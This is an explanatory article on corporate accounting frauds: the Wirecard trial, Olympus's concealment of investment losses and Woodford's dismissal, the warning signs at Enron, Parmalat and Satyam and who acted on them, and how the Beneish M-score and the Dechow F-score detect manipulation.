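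The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, has called the theory of thefts speculation and said there is no sign of them, according to Antenne Bayern. Jaffé concluded that the Asian business had never existed. No document presented so far proves Braun's involvement beyond doubt, but the chat records on his phone were missing when he handed it to prosecutors, according to finanzen.at. Bellenhaus, whose testimony incriminates Braun, can expect a lighter sentence because he confessed.

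Marsalek fled and is living in Moscow under a false identity, according to the broadcaster ZDF and the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Many foreign witnesses could not be found or would not testify. The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* explains that German judges must hear most of the evidence in court, even when a defendant has confessed. The judges tried to shorten the case in February 2025 by limiting it to the ten most important charges, but new points kept coming up, according to finanzen.at's *Terminprobleme* (2026).

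As of 3 December 2026, the 298th day of hearings, the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard* (2026). Prosecutors were due to request sentences the following week, and Braun intended to speak for a full day before the verdict. By then he had spent almost six and a half years in custody. Söller thought a sentence of 12 to 15 years likely, minus that time, and Braun's lawyer has said she will appeal if the court convicts him.

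## How did Olympus hide old losses, and why was its chief executive dismissed?

Olympus sold about 70 per cent of the world's endoscopes, the instruments doctors use to look inside the body, at a high profit, according to Higuchi (樋口) in *オリンパス不正会計事件の事例研究*, a Japanese case study of the fraud. Unlike Wirecard, it had no need to invent a business, but its managers were hiding losses on financial investments. Most of the losses were more than ten years old when the scheme came to light in 2011. That November Olympus appointed an independent committee of five lawyers and an accountant, which reported on 6 December.

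### How the losses left the accounts

In the early 1980s Olympus kept most of its spare money in safe products such as government bonds. It began to speculate in 1985, according to The Japan Times' summary of the committee's findings in *Olympus must clean up its act* (2011). After Japan's asset bubble burst around 1990, Olympus's managers tried to recover its losses with riskier products and lost more. By about 1998 the hidden losses had reached roughly ¥95bn, according to a report on its auditors' liability that Olympus published in January 2012, which took most of its facts from the committee.

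Olympus had not been required to report these losses, because Japanese rules let companies keep investments on their books at the purchase price. From the financial year ending in March 2001, companies had to use market value instead. The use of current values, which had let Enron's managers report profits early, threatened to reveal Olympus's old losses.

Hideo Yamada and Hisashi Mori of the finance department began moving the losses out around March 1998, with advice from outside consultants. Olympus sold the bad investments at their original price to funds that it did not consolidate, a practice known in Japanese as *tobashi*, or "flying away". No independent buyer would have paid that much, so Olympus supplied the funds with about ¥135bn. Some of it went through banks, which lent to the funds and took Olympus's own deposits as security. The rest went through other investment funds that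 passed the money on. The sales and loans took place, but they disguised the fact that Olympus still bore the losses.

Only a few people knew about the scheme, including successive presidents and Minoru Ota, who ran the accounting department until 2001 and then became a corporate auditor. In Japan, corporate auditors monitor a company's directors from the inside and are separate from the external audit firm. Ota therefore had a duty to report a scheme he already knew about, but he kept quiet.

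### What the audit firm found in 1999

KPMG AZSA, as the Japanese member of the KPMG network is now called, was Olympus's external auditor until June 2009. It had already caught the company at a small tobashi. In September 1999 an insider reported that Olympus had sold a loss-making foreign bond to a financial institution just before the half-year accounts closed, planning to buy it back afterwards. The firm made Olympus cancel the trades, report the losses in the trust accounts that held such investments, and close those accounts. Olympus booked a loss of about ¥14bn. This is the firm's own account, given in its defence to a shareholder's lawsuit and set out in the Tokyo District Court's judgment, *損害賠償請求事件* (Courts of Japan, 2024).

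The firm took this as proof that Olympus had cleared out its bad investments, but the much larger scheme was already under way.

The auditor also sent Olympus's banks a form asking whether anyone had a claim on the deposits, but some banks sent back their own printouts, which showed only the balance. The shareholder argued that the firm should have asked again, since an honest answer would have led it to the loans. The firm replied that foreign banks often answered this way, that every balance matched the books, and that a company with so much cash had no obvious reason to borrow against its deposits. According to domain-b's *Olympus used offshore firms to cover up losses*, the committee found that Olympus had told the banks they need not answer the questions about security. A genuine bank reply would have exposed Parmalat, but Olympus's deposits were real, so its auditor needed to know whether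 the company could freely use them.

### Turning a loss into goodwill

The funds owed far more than their investments were worth, and Olympus eventually made up the difference by overpaying for companies. When a buyer pays more for a company than its separate assets are worth after debts, accountants record the excess as an asset called goodwill, which the buyer can write off over several years.

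Suppose Olympus has 100 in cash and a bond that cost 100 but is now worth 20. Interest and fees are left out.

1. Olympus deposits its 100 in a bank, and the bank lends 100 to a fund on the security of the deposit.
2. The fund buys the bond from Olympus for 100.
3. Years later the fund sells the bond for 20 and spends 10 of that on a tiny company.
4. Olympus buys the tiny company from the fund for 90. The fund now has 100 and repays the bank, which releases the deposit.
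5. Olympus writes off the goodwill.

| Olympus's assets | Cash | Bond | Company | Goodwill | Total reported | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| After step 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| After step 4 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| After step 5 | 110 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

By the end the accounts are right again, and the loss of 80 is recorded as a disappointing acquisition. Shareholders may criticise the managers' judgement, but they do not learn that the company speculated with their money and hid the loss.

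Olympus spent about ¥28bn that it could not recover on interest, fund fees and payments to the outsiders who helped hide its losses. The Japan Times puts the hidden losses at ¥117.7bn in 2003, or ¥134.8bn including the cost of the scheme.

### Three small companies

Olympus bought control of Altis, which recycled medical waste; News Chef, which made microwave cookware; and Humalabo, which developed health supplements from mushrooms. It began buying them through an investment fund it had helped set up in 2000. In March 2006 the fund paid up to 287 times as much per share as it had the year before.

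| | Altis | News Chef | Humalabo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per share in 2005 | ¥50,000 | ¥200,000 | ¥50,000 |
| Price per share in March 2006 | ¥5.79m | ¥4.45m | ¥14.4m |
| Total paid by April 2008 | ¥28.8bn | ¥21.4bn | ¥23.2bn |
| Written off by March 2009 | ¥19.6bn | ¥17.7bn | ¥18.4bn |

Nobumasa Yokoo, the consultant who steered Olympus towards the three companies, had himself been listed as president of News Chef, according to Reuters' *Olympus scandal wiki*.

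In February 2008 the board approved buying more shares in the three companies for up to ¥61.4bn, although its papers noted that an outside valuation was still on order. The valuation was dated a week after the meeting, and the four corporate auditors apparently never looked at it. KPMG AZSA had warned them three months earlier that the investment was very large and a serious risk. The Jamaica Observer (2011) reported that the committee also criticised a meeting at which directors approved part of the scheme in 15 minutes.

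KPMG AZSA says it read the contracts and minutes, visited the companies' offices and factories, and interviewed Olympus directors, including the president, Tsuyoshi Kikukawa, about the business reasons for the deal. But the committee later found that Kikukawa was one of three people who had known about the hidden losses.

### The Gyrus adviser

Olympus covered the rest of the losses through a larger and more plausible purchase, the British medical equipment maker Gyrus, which it bought for about $2bn in February 2008. Its adviser was Axes America, a small firm set up by Hajime Sagawa. According to a glossary that Olympus published with its report on directors' liability, Sagawa also set up a Cayman Islands company, Axam, to receive the money. He did so on 19 November 2007, the day the board approved the Gyrus deal and the adviser's contract.

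The contract entitled Axes to a fee of 5 per cent of the purchase price, mostly in share options, and to warrants, which are rights to buy further shares. Axes passed the options and warrants to Axam for $24m. In September 2008 Olympus bought back the warrants for $50m and exchanged the options, valued at $177m, for preference shares that paid Axam 85 per cent of Gyrus's expected profit after tax. Two months later Axam asked Olympus to buy the preference shares and valued them at more than $530m. Olympus eventually paid $620m.

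With $17m in cash fees, the total fee came to $687m, more than a third of the price of Gyrus. The accounting firm PwC later advised that a normal fee would be about 1 per cent, or 2 per cent at most, which would have been $20m to $40m on this deal.

### KPMG AZSA objects, and loses the audit

In December 2008 KPMG AZSA told the corporate auditors that the adviser's fee looked too high. The following April it put its concerns in writing and mentioned a legal procedure that can lead to an auditor reporting a company to the regulator. The firm later said it had meant only to stop Olympus from announcing results before the audit was finished.

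The corporate auditors hired three outside experts, who reported on 17 May 2009 that they had found no breach of duty by the directors but gave no opinion on the value of the preference shares. KPMG AZSA issued a clean opinion three days later. According to the shareholder's claim, Olympus told KPMG AZSA the next day that it would not renew the firm's contract.

At KPMG AZSA's urging, Olympus wrote off three-quarters of what it had paid for the three small companies. This was the correct accounting, but the managers had planned to get rid of the loss the same way, only more slowly. In June KPMG also made the board cancel its decision to buy Axam's preference shares. Olympus then replaced KPMG with Ernst & Young ShinNihon, and nine months later the board approved the purchase again at a higher price. In an email that later became public, Kikukawa wrote that Olympus had changed auditors after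 disagreeing with KPMG over Gyrus.

KPMG, however, stated that it could not form an opinion on Gyrus's own accounts for the same financial year and that Gyrus had not kept proper accounting records.

### Woodford's letters

Michael Woodford, a British manager who had joined Olympus in 1981 and run its European business, became president in April 2011. Kikukawa stayed on as chairman. In July the Japanese monthly magazine FACTA questioned the prices Olympus had paid for the three companies and Gyrus. Woodford, who doesn't speak Japanese, heard about the article from colleagues in Germany. Woodford says Kikukawa admitted telling staff not to mention it to him, explaining that Woodford was too busy.

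Starting on 23 September, Woodford sent Mori and Kikukawa six letters. He raised the payments at a board meeting on 30 September and took on the additional role of chief executive the next day. He hired PwC to examine the Gyrus fee. PwC could not confirm improper conduct but did not rule it out.

In the last letter, *Serious Governance Concerns Relating to the Company's M&A Activities* (2011), dated 11 October, Woodford listed the payments to Axes and Axam and the write-offs at the three companies, and put the total damage to shareholders at $1.3bn. He pointed out that nobody at Olympus could tell him who owned Axam, which the Cayman authorities had struck off their register three months after the $620m payment. He asked Kikukawa and Mori to resign, which he thought would let the company handle the matter discreetly, and said he would otherwise take his concerns to "the appropriate parties".

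Woodford had found the fraud's weakest point by asking who had received the money and for what, but he had not discovered the tobashi. In his letter, he blamed "calamitous errors and exceptionally poor judgement" and did not mention old investment losses.

He sent copies to the other directors, the corporate auditors, five senior Ernst & Young partners around the world and a lawyer. One of the corporate auditors was Yamada, who had helped set up the scheme in 1998.

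### The dismissal

Kikukawa called an emergency board meeting for 14 October. He dropped the agenda and proposed removing Woodford as president and chief executive. Woodford was not allowed to speak or vote, and every other director present voted to dismiss him. The company announced that he had differed with the other managers over "management direction and method", and that this was making decisions difficult. Kikukawa told staff that Woodford had ignored the established way of making decisions. Woodford said the board had dismissed him for asking about the acquisitions.

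The committee's findings support Woodford. When he raised the suspect deals, the board "responded by dismissing him without any investigation", according to the passage quoted in GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan's governance*. Cultural friction may have been real, since he was a foreigner and had bypassed his colleagues to consult outside accountants. But dismissing him for that would still have left his questions about Axam unanswered, and the directors had his letter.

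Most of the directors probably did not know about the hidden losses, because the finance department reported them only to a small circle. Even without understanding tobashi, they could have seen that the company had paid an unknown Cayman firm more than 17 times the highest normal fee. Woodford was chief executive, sat on the board and had a report from a leading accounting firm, but he could not get the other directors to examine the payment.

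Investors and the press had more effect. Woodford flew to London, went to the newspapers and gave documents to Britain's Serious Fraud Office. Olympus defended the deals and talked of suing him, but its shares lost about three-quarters of their value within five weeks. Kikukawa resigned as chairman and president on 26 October, still insisting that nothing was wrong. On 8 November Olympus admitted that it had used the acquisitions to cover investment losses.

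### Blame, fines and settlements

The committee called the management "rotten to the core". It found no evidence that executives had profited personally, according to Insurance Journal (2011), and it blamed outside helpers for prolonging the cover-up. Its chairman, the former Supreme Court judge Tatsuo Kainaka, said there was no evidence for press rumours about organised crime, according to VOA's *Panel Blames ‘Rotten’ Senior Management for Japan’s Olympus Scandal* (2011). The committee also found that Olympus had favoured people who shared the secret. The careers of Ota and Yamada, who both became corporate auditors, fit that finding.

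The committee criticised both audit firms for failing to expose the fraud. The panel behind the January 2012 report cleared them because it found that the managers had hidden the scheme too well, and held five current or former corporate auditors liable instead. Its finding on the firms is less reliable because both had refused to hand over most of their working papers. Ernst & Young ShinNihon had given clean opinions in 2010 and 2011. KPMG AZSA says that at the handover it told Ernst & Young ShinNihon about unusual transactions and a disagreement with management, and pointed it to the letters. The shareholder who sued said KPMG AZSA had kept its real doubts to itself.

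In July 2013 a Tokyo court fined Olympus ¥700m for false accounts. Kikukawa, Mori and Yamada avoided prison. Only two securities brokers who had helped with the fraud went to jail, for three to four years. In 2019 judges ordered three former board members to pay ¥59.4bn in a suit shareholders brought on the company's behalf.

Woodford tried to win his job back with a new board. Foreign investors supported him, but the big Japanese shareholders did not, and he gave up in January 2012. Olympus later paid him a reported £10m to settle his claim for wrongful dismissal. A shareholder's ¥212.8bn suit against KPMG AZSA failed in December 2024.

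## What warning signs were there, and who read them?

At each of the five companies, someone could see that something was odd well before the collapse. Noticing most of the signs took less expertise than explaining the frauds behind them.

| Sign | Example | Knowledge needed to notice it | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures that do not fit together | Parmalat kept borrowing while reporting billions in cash | Reading two lines of a balance sheet | The cash may be hard to move |
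| Refusal to produce documents | Wirecard never gave KPMG its list of customers | Knowing what to ask for | Trade secrets or privacy law |
| Insiders on both sides of a deal | Enron traded with its finance chief's partnerships | Reading a footnote | A buyer who knows the assets can act faster |
| Sudden departures | Skilling resigned after about six months as chief executive | None | Illness, family or exhaustion |
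| Attacks on questioners | Olympus dismissed Woodford | None | Some critics are wrong or want the shares to fall |

Warning signs are easier to notice than to interpret. Enron's footnotes disclosed that a senior manager ran partnerships that traded with the company, but Powers and colleagues needed about three months and access to Enron's files to work out how the trades had affected its profit.

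### Weil's subtraction

On 20 September 2000 the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* published an article by Jonathan Weil about the profits of energy traders. To find how much of a company's profit was unrealised, or not yet collected, Weil subtracted the net value of its trading contracts at the end of one quarter from their net value at the end of the next. Some companies also disclosed the figure in their cash flow statements.

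Enron confirmed Weil's result. In the second quarter of 2000 it had booked $747m of unrealised gains, without which its $609m profit before interest and tax would have been a loss. Causey, the chief accounting officer, told Weil that the estimates were conservative and that the average contract lasted only two years, though some electricity contracts ran for 25.

Anyone with Enron's filings could have done this simple calculation. But Weil did not allege fraud, and two other Houston energy companies also reported large unrealised gains. These made up 71 per cent of Dynegy's profit that quarter and about a third of El Paso's trading profit.

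### Chanos and the 7 per cent return

A friend showed the article to James Chanos, who ran Kynikos Associates, a New York investment firm that specialised in short selling. Chanos later told the U.S. House of Representatives that none of his seven investment professionals was a certified accountant or had ever dealt with Enron. They started with its 1999 annual report.

Enron was earning about 7 per cent a year before tax on the capital it used, a surprisingly low return for a company that dominated its market and booked years of profit on the day it signed a contract. Chanos thought this capital probably cost about 9 per cent, counting both lenders' interest and the return shareholders would expect. By his estimate, Enron was earning less than its capital cost. His firm, Kynikos, began betting against the shares in November 2000.

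Other signs added to Chanos's confidence. He read the footnotes about related-party deals "over and over again" but could not work out how the deals affected Enron. Senior managers were selling their shares, which he considered "not damning by itself". Senator Byron Dorgan said at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that 29 executives and directors had sold over $1bn of shares between 1999 and mid-2001. Enron was also telling analysts that its broadband business was worth $20 to $30 a share while other broadband companies were losing most of their market value. Chanos knew this because he had already bet against several of them.

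In early 2001 the short seller Jim Chanos, founder of Kynikos Associates, invited Wall Street analysts to his office to discuss Enron. Many conceded that they had no way to analyse the company and were simply trusting it. When Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, resigned in August, Kynikos increased its bet against the company.

Chanos gave these reasons in February 2002, after Enron had collapsed, but he had placed the bet more than a year before the bankruptcy. His reasoning showed that the shares were overpriced, not that managers were lying. Even in his written statement to Congress, he listed Enron among companies that overstate their earnings, separately from those engaged in "outright fraud".

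### McLean's question

According to Sherman's *Enron*, Chanos tipped off Bethany McLean, a reporter at *Fortune*, in February 2001. Weil's article had prompted Chanos, so the critics were not independent of one another.

McLean (2001), in *Is Enron overpriced?*, asked how the company made its money. Its shares traded at about 55 times annual earnings, more than two and a half times the multiple for Duke Energy, a competitor. When she asked credit analysts, one at Standard & Poor's laughed and said, "If you figure it out, let me know." Like Chanos, she reported a 7 per cent return on capital, about what US government bonds paid with far less risk. Enron had talked of reducing its debt, but the debt had risen by $3.9bn in nine months.

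Her most striking figure was the cash from Enron's operations, which came to only $100m in the first nine months of 2000 and would have been negative without $410m in tax breaks on employees' share options. Skilling told her that the full-year figures would show a dramatic improvement, and they did. Enron reported billions of dollars of operating cash for the year, nearly all of it from the last three months. Much of it came from the disguised loans and sales to outside entities that the examiner later identified. An investor who treated cash as the decisive test would have concluded in spring 2001 that Enron had passed.

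Enron attacked its critics. Skilling said that people who raised questions had not studied the business and wanted "to throw rocks at us". He also called McLean unethical, according to Marquette Wire. Fastow told her that Enron did not want anyone to know where it was making money. That was less suspicious than it now sounds, because trading firms guard their positions. McLean pointed out that part of Goldman Sachs's business was just as hard for outsiders to understand.

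Some analysts saw a warning sign at Enron and counted it as a strength. Enron booked $756m of gains from selling investments in 1999, and an analyst at UBS Warburg described such sales as an "enormous earnings vehicle" that managers could often call upon when needed. He understood that this let Enron choose when to report profit. Thirteen of the 18 analysts who followed the company rated it a buy.

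McLean has been modest about her article. During the later criminal trial, she said she would never have believed Enron could fail by the end of the year, and that she had been "as naive as the rest of us", according to Talking Biz News' *Fortune's Bethany McLean talks to media about her role in Enron scandal*.

### Watkins's letter

Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, could see what outsiders could not. She had spent eight years at Andersen before Fastow hired her in 1993. When Fastow heard about an early challenge she had made to Enron's accounting, he told her to keep out of it, according to Accountancy Age's *Profile* (2003), and she moved to another part of the company.

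In June 2001 Sherron Watkins went back to work for Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, reviewing assets that the company might sell. Financial vehicles called the Raptors were supposed to protect Enron against losses on some of them, but analyses from staff showed the losses coming back to Enron as its shares fell. Watkins told the U.S. House of Representatives that colleagues explained this to her "with no concern in their voice". They assumed that some accounting rule allowed it.

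Watkins wrote anonymously to Lay on 14 August, the day Skilling resigned, and met him on 22 August. Her letter said she feared Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" (Mulligan, 2006, *Whistle Blower Recounts Enron Tale*). At the meeting she pointed out that the Raptors owed Enron more than $700m, had no other business, and must therefore have lost the money. She urged Lay to find out who would bear the loss. If Enron's shareholders would bear it, the hedges were false.

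Lay did not need to know accounting to ask that question. Enron's risk department had already written down much of the answer, and Watkins gave him the document. In it, staff noted that the new Raptor structure transferred risk "in the form of stock dilution", which meant shareholders would bear that risk by owning a smaller part of the company.

Rex Rogers, a senior in-house lawyer at Enron, responded by asking how she could possibly be right when Andersen and Vinson & Elkins, Enron's outside law firm, would not risk their firms by giving bad advice.

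### The lawyers' review

Watkins had asked Lay not to use Vinson & Elkins because it had worked on the partnership deals, but Enron hired the firm anyway. *Class 4*, a set of law school course materials (Baird and Picker, 2002), reprints the firm's letter of 15 October. The lawyers asked Andersen about its own work, but they had agreed with Enron's general counsel at the start not to second-guess Andersen's accounting, analyse every transaction or interview former employees.

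They concluded that the facts did not justify a wider investigation, though they warned of "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Yet they had recorded the main facts. They wrote that critics could argue the Raptor deals had no true outside party, and they repeated Watkins's question about who would bear the loss.

The lawyers also looked into Watkins's claim that LJM2 had received a fee that repaid its whole investment in the Raptors. She admitted that she had only heard rumours. The lawyers found that the fees were small, but Fastow and Causey told them that an early payment on Enron share options had returned at least as much as LJM2 had invested. Watkins was right that LJM2 had recovered its money, though not through a fee. Andersen said it was comfortable with the arrangement, and the lawyers did not investigate further. The next day Enron announced the $544m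 charge for ending the Raptors.

Max Hendrick, one of the reviewing lawyers, testified in 2006 that many of Watkins's concerns came from office gossip and footnotes, according to Graczyk's *Outside law firm probed complaints*. In Lay's defense, he had listened to her and ordered a review within days. Watkins told Congress that Skilling and Fastow had duped Lay and that he did not grasp how serious the problem was. But Lay had helped set the limits of the review, according to Hendrick's testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Law Firm Conducted Cursory Probe, Witness Says*.

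Enron's head of human resources told Watkins that Fastow wanted her fired. Two days after she met Lay, Jordan, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, emailed Enron advice on how to handle her, *Confidential Employee Matter* (2001). He recommended giving her a comparable job and not retaliating. At Enron's request, he also summarised the legal risks of dismissing employees like her, and noted that Texas law did not then protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron moved Watkins to human resources. She had not gone to the SEC or the press, and the public learned of her letter only in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

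### Parmalat's borrowing and Satyam's family deal

Parmalat's puzzling figures were visible in its accounts. It reported around €4bn in cash and securities and €6.4bn of debt, yet it kept issuing bonds. Companies usually pay more on their debts than they earn on their deposits. If the gap was three percentage points, holding €4bn in cash instead of repaying debt would have cost Parmalat €120m a year. Investors noticed, and when the company proposed another bond issue in February 2003, ten months before the collapse, its shares fell sharply and it withdrew the plan.

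Satyam's clearest sign came much later. On 16 December 2008 its board approved spending about $1.6bn on two companies linked to Raju's family, a property developer and a construction firm, both named Maytas (Satyam spelled backwards). Shareholders did not need to understand the accounts to object to a software company buying its chairman's family businesses, and Satyam dropped the plan within a day as its New York shares lost about half their value. Shareholders mistakenly thought Raju was taking real cash out of Satyam, when he was trying to replace cash that existed only on its books.

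That same week an anonymous writer emailed Krishna Palepu, an independent director and a Harvard Business School professor, to say that Satyam's accounts were false. Palepu passed the message on, and it reached the auditors. One of their partners reportedly replied that there was no truth in the allegation, and the audit committee's discussion was delayed until January. Raju confessed before it took place.

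### Were the signs plain?

The writer Malcolm Gladwell has argued that Enron disclosed what investors needed to understand its finances and that too few of them made the effort, according to Econlib. Weil's calculation supports him, but Chanos tried and still could not understand the related-party notes. Watkins, who knew the deals from inside, thought readers of the 2000 accounts would conclude from the Raptor note that a $500m gain had cancelled a $500m loss, when nobody outside Enron had covered the loss.

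People who know how a story ended also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at more than half. Groups told that a different outcome had happened rated that outcome as more likely too. In a further experiment, people asked to answer as if they did not know the result were still influenced by it.

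Hindsight bias also affects judgements of blame. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a flood risk to two groups. In the group that had to decide in advance, about a quarter thought a city should pay for a precaution. In the group that learned the flood had happened, more than half thought the city had been negligent not to pay for it.

Much of the evidence against Enron's overseers was gathered with hindsight. After the bankruptcy, for example, a merchant banker calculated that Enron's trading margin had fallen from 5.26 per cent in early 1998 to 1.65 per cent in late 2001, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Financial Troubles Reached Core Trading, Marketing Operations". Weil's and McLean's articles and Watkins's letter are better evidence because they predate the bankruptcy.

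Sound companies showed many of the same signs. In 2013 Apple sold $17bn of bonds while holding about $145bn in cash and investments, because most of the money was abroad and bringing it home would have meant a large tax bill. Executives who are paid in shares often sell them, and plenty of chief executives leave suddenly. Enron's peers were just as opaque, although Dynegy is a doubtful example of a sound company, since it paid $3m in 2002 to settle SEC charges that included presenting a loan as cash from its operations. The five companies were chosen because they collapsed, so we cannot tell from them how often such signs are false alarms.

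The signs were clear enough to justify a question, but usually not to prove fraud. The strong signs were those that raised a question a sound company could easily have answered. Apple could say where its cash was, for example, but Olympus could not say who owned the firm it had paid $620m.

### Who acted

Many of the people who acted had money or a story at stake. Chanos profited as Enron's shares fell, Satyam's shareholders were protecting their investment, and reporters at *Fortune*, the FT and FACTA had articles to publish. Watkins and Woodford were exceptions, because they risked their jobs by asking questions.

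Having money at stake did not always lead people to act on the warning signs. Enron's shareholders could lose their whole investment, but selling while the price was rising meant giving up gains. One portfolio manager who owned the shares told McLean, "I'm somewhat afraid of it." Chanos thought most Wall Street analysts were "hopelessly conflicted" because Enron paid their firms for banking and advice. One analyst admitted to him that Enron's profits were a black box, but asked who he was to argue as long as the company delivered.

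## Can a formula pick out companies that manipulate their accounts?

Weil, Chanos and Watkins each examined Enron closely, but their work doesn't show how many sound companies would have looked just as bad. Researchers can find out by applying one formula to every listed company and counting the false alarms as well as the frauds. The best-known formulas, the M-score and the F-score, use published accounts to estimate how likely manipulation is.

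### The M-score

*The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999), published two years before Enron collapsed, compared 74 companies that had manipulated their profits with 2,332 others from the same industries and years. Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, built his formula on eight ratios. Seven compare one year with the year before, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth is accruals as a share of total assets.

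| Ratio | How to calculate it | What it is meant to catch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables (DSRI) | Money owed by customers ÷ sales, this year over last | Sales that nobody has paid for | 0.920 |
| Gross margin (GMI) | (Sales − cost of goods) ÷ sales, last year over this | Shrinking margins, a motive to cheat | 0.528 |
| Asset quality (AQI) | Share of assets other than current assets and property, plant and equipment, this year over last | Costs recorded as assets | 0.404 |
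| Sales growth (SGI) | Sales, this year over last | Pressure to keep growing | 0.892 |
| Depreciation (DEPI) | Depreciation ÷ (depreciation + property, plant and equipment), last year over this | Slower write-offs that raise profit | 0.115 |
| Overheads (SGAI) | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last | Falling efficiency, a motive to cheat | −0.172 |
| Debt (LVGI) | (Long-term debt + current liabilities) ÷ total assets, this year over last | Pressure from lenders | −0.327 |
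| Accruals (TATA) | Accruals ÷ total assets | Profit without cash | 4.679 |

The score is the weighted sum of the ratios minus 4.840. The weights on the overheads and debt ratios are negative, although Beneish had expected both ratios to rise at companies that manipulate their accounts. Neither ratio reliably separated manipulators from other companies.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, explains that Beneish used the normal distribution, or bell curve, to convert the score into a probability of manipulation. The probability is the share of the curve below the score. A company with no accruals and no change in any ratio scores −2.48, which gives a probability of 0.7 per cent. The usual cut-off of −1.78 corresponds to about 3.75 per cent.

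The right cut-off depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If missing a manipulator costs an investor 26 times as much as avoiding an honest company, it makes sense to avoid any company whose probability of manipulation is above one in 27, or 3.7 per cent. Some analysts use a cut-off score of −2.22 instead, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3 per cent and suits an investor for whom missing a manipulator costs about 75 times as much as avoiding an honest company.

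With a cutoff of −1.78, the formula caught about three-quarters of the manipulators Beneish had fitted it to and wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of the other companies. On companies he had kept out of the fitting, it caught half the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of the rest. The second test is fairer, but it included only a couple of dozen manipulators, so its rates are rough.

### The Cornell students and Enron

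In spring 1998 six students at Cornell University's business school spent about six weeks analysing Enron for a class. They applied an early version of Beneish's M-score, not yet published in its final form, to the 1997 accounts. Harrington's *Formulas for detection* (2005) reports six of their ratios and their total score of −1.89. The published weights show how much each ratio added to the total.

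| Ratio | Enron | Typical manipulator (median) | Ratio × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 1.526 | 1.411 | 1.361 |
| Gross margin | 1.448 | 1.036 | 0.765 |
| Asset quality | 1.308 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| Receivables | 0.625 | 1.281 | 0.575 |
| Overheads | 0.649 | 0.960 | −0.112 |
| Debt | 1.041 | 1.030 | −0.340 |
| Depreciation and accruals together | | | 0.173 |
| Constant | | | −4.840 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.89** |

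Enron's score was above the students' cut-off of −2.22, and they wrote that the company "may be manipulating its earnings". Enron would not have been flagged under the −1.78 cut-off. If its sales had stayed level, its score would have been −2.36, too low to be flagged under either cut-off.

The students knew this and looked into the growth. They attributed it to Enron's purchase of PGE, an electricity company, and found "no cause for concern" in the other ratios, according to the passage in Bayesian Heresy's *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron* (2007). They still recommended selling the shares, then at $48, because they thought the stock was overvalued and Enron's strategy was much riskier than its competitors'. The shares almost doubled over the next two years.

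Later retellings leave out the students' second thoughts. Marketplace's *This little known accounting measure is ringing economic warning bell* (2023), for example, presents the exercise as a notable success for the M-score. Enron's later restatement confirmed that its 1997 accounts were false, but the score did not depend on the debt Enron had left out. The debt ratio has a negative weight, so including that debt would have lowered that part of the score.

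### The F-score

Dechow, Ge and colleagues used far more cases in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011). They read the 2,190 enforcement releases on accounting and auditing that the SEC issued between 1982 and 2005, and found 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of accounts. They wanted a score that anyone could calculate for any company, so they compared the misstated years with nearly all other company-years in a large database instead of matching companies by industry.

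The simplest version of the formula has seven variables. Others were tested, and those that added little were dropped. A worked example applies the formula to Enron's accounts for 2000.

| Variable | Weight | Enron, 2000 | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals, counted broadly ÷ average assets | 0.790 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Rise in money owed by customers ÷ average assets | 2.518 | 0.176 | 0.444 |
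| Rise in inventory ÷ average assets | 1.191 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Soft assets (all but cash and property, plant and equipment) ÷ total assets | 1.979 | 0.800 | 1.583 |
| Growth in cash sales | 0.171 | 1.333 | 0.228 |
| Change in return on assets | −0.932 | −0.013 | 0.012 |
| Issued shares or debt in the year (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 1.029 | 1 | 1.029 |
| Constant | | | −7.893 |
| **Total** | | | **−4.575** |

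The next step turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, which divides *e* raised to the total by one plus that number. For Enron this gives 0.0103 ÷ 1.0103, or 1.02 per cent. The last step divides this probability by the share of years in the sample that were misstated, which was 494 of 133,461, or 0.37 per cent. Enron's F-score is therefore 1.02 ÷ 0.37, or 2.76.

An F-score of 1 means average risk, and Dechow and colleagues call anything above 2.45 high risk. Enron's risk was nearly three times the average, which put it in the high-risk group, but its estimated probability of misstatement was still only 1 per cent. Soft assets, which included its trading contracts, contributed the most to the score, while accruals contributed almost nothing. The researchers calculated Enron's score in retrospect, using a formula they had derived from cases the SEC had already pursued.

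With a cut-off of 1, the F-score flagged 339 of the 494 misstated years (69 per cent), but also 48,282 of the other company-years (36 per cent). With a cut-off of 2.45, it flagged 93 misstated years (19 per cent) and 6,665 others (5 per cent). Adding staff numbers, leases and share returns hardly helped. The basic version placed 51 per cent of the misstated years in the riskiest fifth of all company-years, and the version with everything added placed 48 per cent there.

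F-scores typically rose for up to three years before the misstatement the SEC identified. Dechow and colleagues suggest that managers may use up the legal room for optimistic estimates before they break the rules, or may expand too fast and start to manipulate when the growth they hoped for does not come. In either case, a high score may point to a company that has not yet done anything illegal.

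### Why most flags are wrong

The base rate, the share of all companies that are manipulating their accounts, greatly affects how reliable a formula's flags are. Suppose 50 of 10,000 company-years involve manipulation, a base rate of 0.5 per cent. The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of those 50 the formula catches and how many of the other 9,950 it flags by mistake.

| Test | Manipulators flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
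|---|---|---|---|
| M-score, at the rates in Beneish's second test | 25 | 716 | 3.4% |
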